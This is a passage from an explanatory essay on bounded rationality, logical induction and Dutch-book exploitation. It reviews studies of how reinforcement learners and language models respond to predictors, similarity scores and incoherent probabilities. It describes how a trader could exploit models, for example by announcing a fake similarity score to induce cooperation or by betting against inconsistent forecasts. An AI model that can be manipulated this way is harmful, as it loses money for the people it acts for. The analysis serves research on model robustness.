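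Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed for this situation, sets a weaker standard. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices at which traders may bet. The agent may lose money while learning, but no trader with an efficiently computable strategy may make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a related standard for choices. One of their examples is a simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a program can take either a guaranteed reward of 1/2 or an option that pays 1 if the program chooses the guaranteed reward on this occasion and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its own code could not choose optimally. If it knew it would take the guaranteed reward, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. If it knew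 it would take the other option, that option would be worth 0, which is less than the guaranteed 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider an agent that faces an endless series of choices. In round t it picks an option, estimates its reward as e(t), and receives r(t), which always lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

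- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. In symbols, the limit of (1/T) × Σ (e(t) − r(t)) over the first T rounds must not be above 0.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

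In the simplified offer, one hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises 1/2. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2, and by the first condition its average reward must be at least 1/2 too. The other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes it must shrink to zero.

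The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain payoff in each round, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to money extraction. The theorem also covers the two-day sale, since refusing costs nothing on either day. Such an agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

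They show that such an agent can exist by describing an auction that a program could run in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and collects whatever the option earns. In the original Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis relying on causal expectations might bid $0.50 for the right to buy a box. Buying the box would lose another $0.25 on average, so the hypothesis would lose about $0.75 each time it won the auction and would soon run out of money. Small allowances would let it try again, but less and less often.

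This standard is more lenient than logical induction's in one respect, because it limits only the average loss. An agent that bought a box in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 purchases in the first million rounds and lose about $250. Its average loss per round would fall toward zero even though its total loss would grow without limit.

Neither standard offers much protection over a short period. *ARCHES* notes that logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation an agent needs for a given task. An agent can also meet a long-run guarantee and still lose a lot to a trader who makes one very large sale early on.

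Oesterheld and colleagues do not require their agent to randomise. Learning theorists often require a program to have low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of its advisers would have done. In the simplified offer, a program can meet this requirement only if it has randomness that its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think the requirement is implausible as a condition of rationality, because an agent that minimises this kind of regret may earn less.

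*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) examines how large a sure loss can be for a model whose present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the present forecast and this average give to any event. If the model can't lose more than it has, a bookie's guaranteed profit is at most D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or 20% when D = 0.25. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models to withstand bookies who look for increasingly complex inconsistencies. It predicts that a model trained at one level of complexity will be coherent in new cases at that level or below, but not at the next level up.

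### What trained systems do

No one seems to have published a test of the predictor pumps on a trained system. The closest experiments study how such systems respond to predictors or copies, and how often their probabilities expose them to an ordinary Dutch book.

In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards by trial and error, in Newcomb-like environments. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* explains that these environments can respond to what the agent would have done if its latest observation had been different, and that one-boxing is clearly optimal when Newcomb's problem takes this form.

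Suppose such a learner faces the Adversarial Offer. It records the average profit from each option, usually takes the option with the highest average, and occasionally tries another at random. The seller knows which option it currently ranks highest, but can't predict its random choices. While it ranks declining highest, she fills both boxes, so an experimental purchase earns it $2 and makes that box look attractive. The learner then starts buying that box, but the seller now leaves it empty, so the learner loses $1 on each purchase until its average profit from the box falls below zero.

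The learner never settles on one option, but its total loss on each box can't exceed $1, because it stops buying once its past purchases have lost money. If the seller has also copied the learner's random seed, she can predict its experiments too, and it loses $1 on every experimental purchase.

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors wrote a set of questions for language models about problems like Newcomb's. Its current form, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the problems. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT, as Oesterheld and co-authors had found earlier. If models traded in line with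 these answers, the more capable ones would be safer from sellers of boxes and more exposed to blackmail letters. But a model's answers about decision theory may be a poor guide to how it trades.

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses at each level.

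| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from some point between 60% and 80% upwards |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often at 80%, in 70% of responses, and then less often, down to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

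When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Models that cooperated usually cited their own payoff in their written reasoning, not the welfare of both players. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an evidential decision theorist would. The calculation depends on what the other player does when the choices are not linked. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's example, cooperating is better when the score is above 50% if an unlinked player always defects, and above 75% if it always does the opposite of what the model does. Most models that reasoned this way assumed that an unlinked player always defects.

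Some of this cooperation would be easy to exploit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. A trader could announce a high score, defect, and take the larger payoff without predicting anything. These results may not hold for the strongest systems, since most of the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those companies' smaller ones.

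Ordinary Dutch books also work against language models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. A trader could buy bets on the first two and sell a bet on the combination, which reverses the trades in the example of the two horses. With a total stake of $1 divided equally among the three bets, the trader would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

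The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent probabilities also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each main question in a separate session, as different customers might, so it could not check one answer against another. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the inconsistencies ten times as large.

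*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in three other ways. It checks whether a model gives an event the same probability under different descriptions, whether the model gives an event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, and whether the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

Language models' preferences can also be inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' choices depend on how the experimenter presents the options. It warns that if a model's preferences were circular, a trader could repeatedly take money from the person the model acts for, much as the dean collected bribes from the academic.

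For now, a trader who wanted to take money from language models would probably begin with inconsistencies of this kind, which can be exploited without a predictor. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the guaranteed profit against the least coherent model was about 20 cents per dollar staked. A seller of $1 boxes whose forecasts were right 60% of the time could average at most roughly the same amount.
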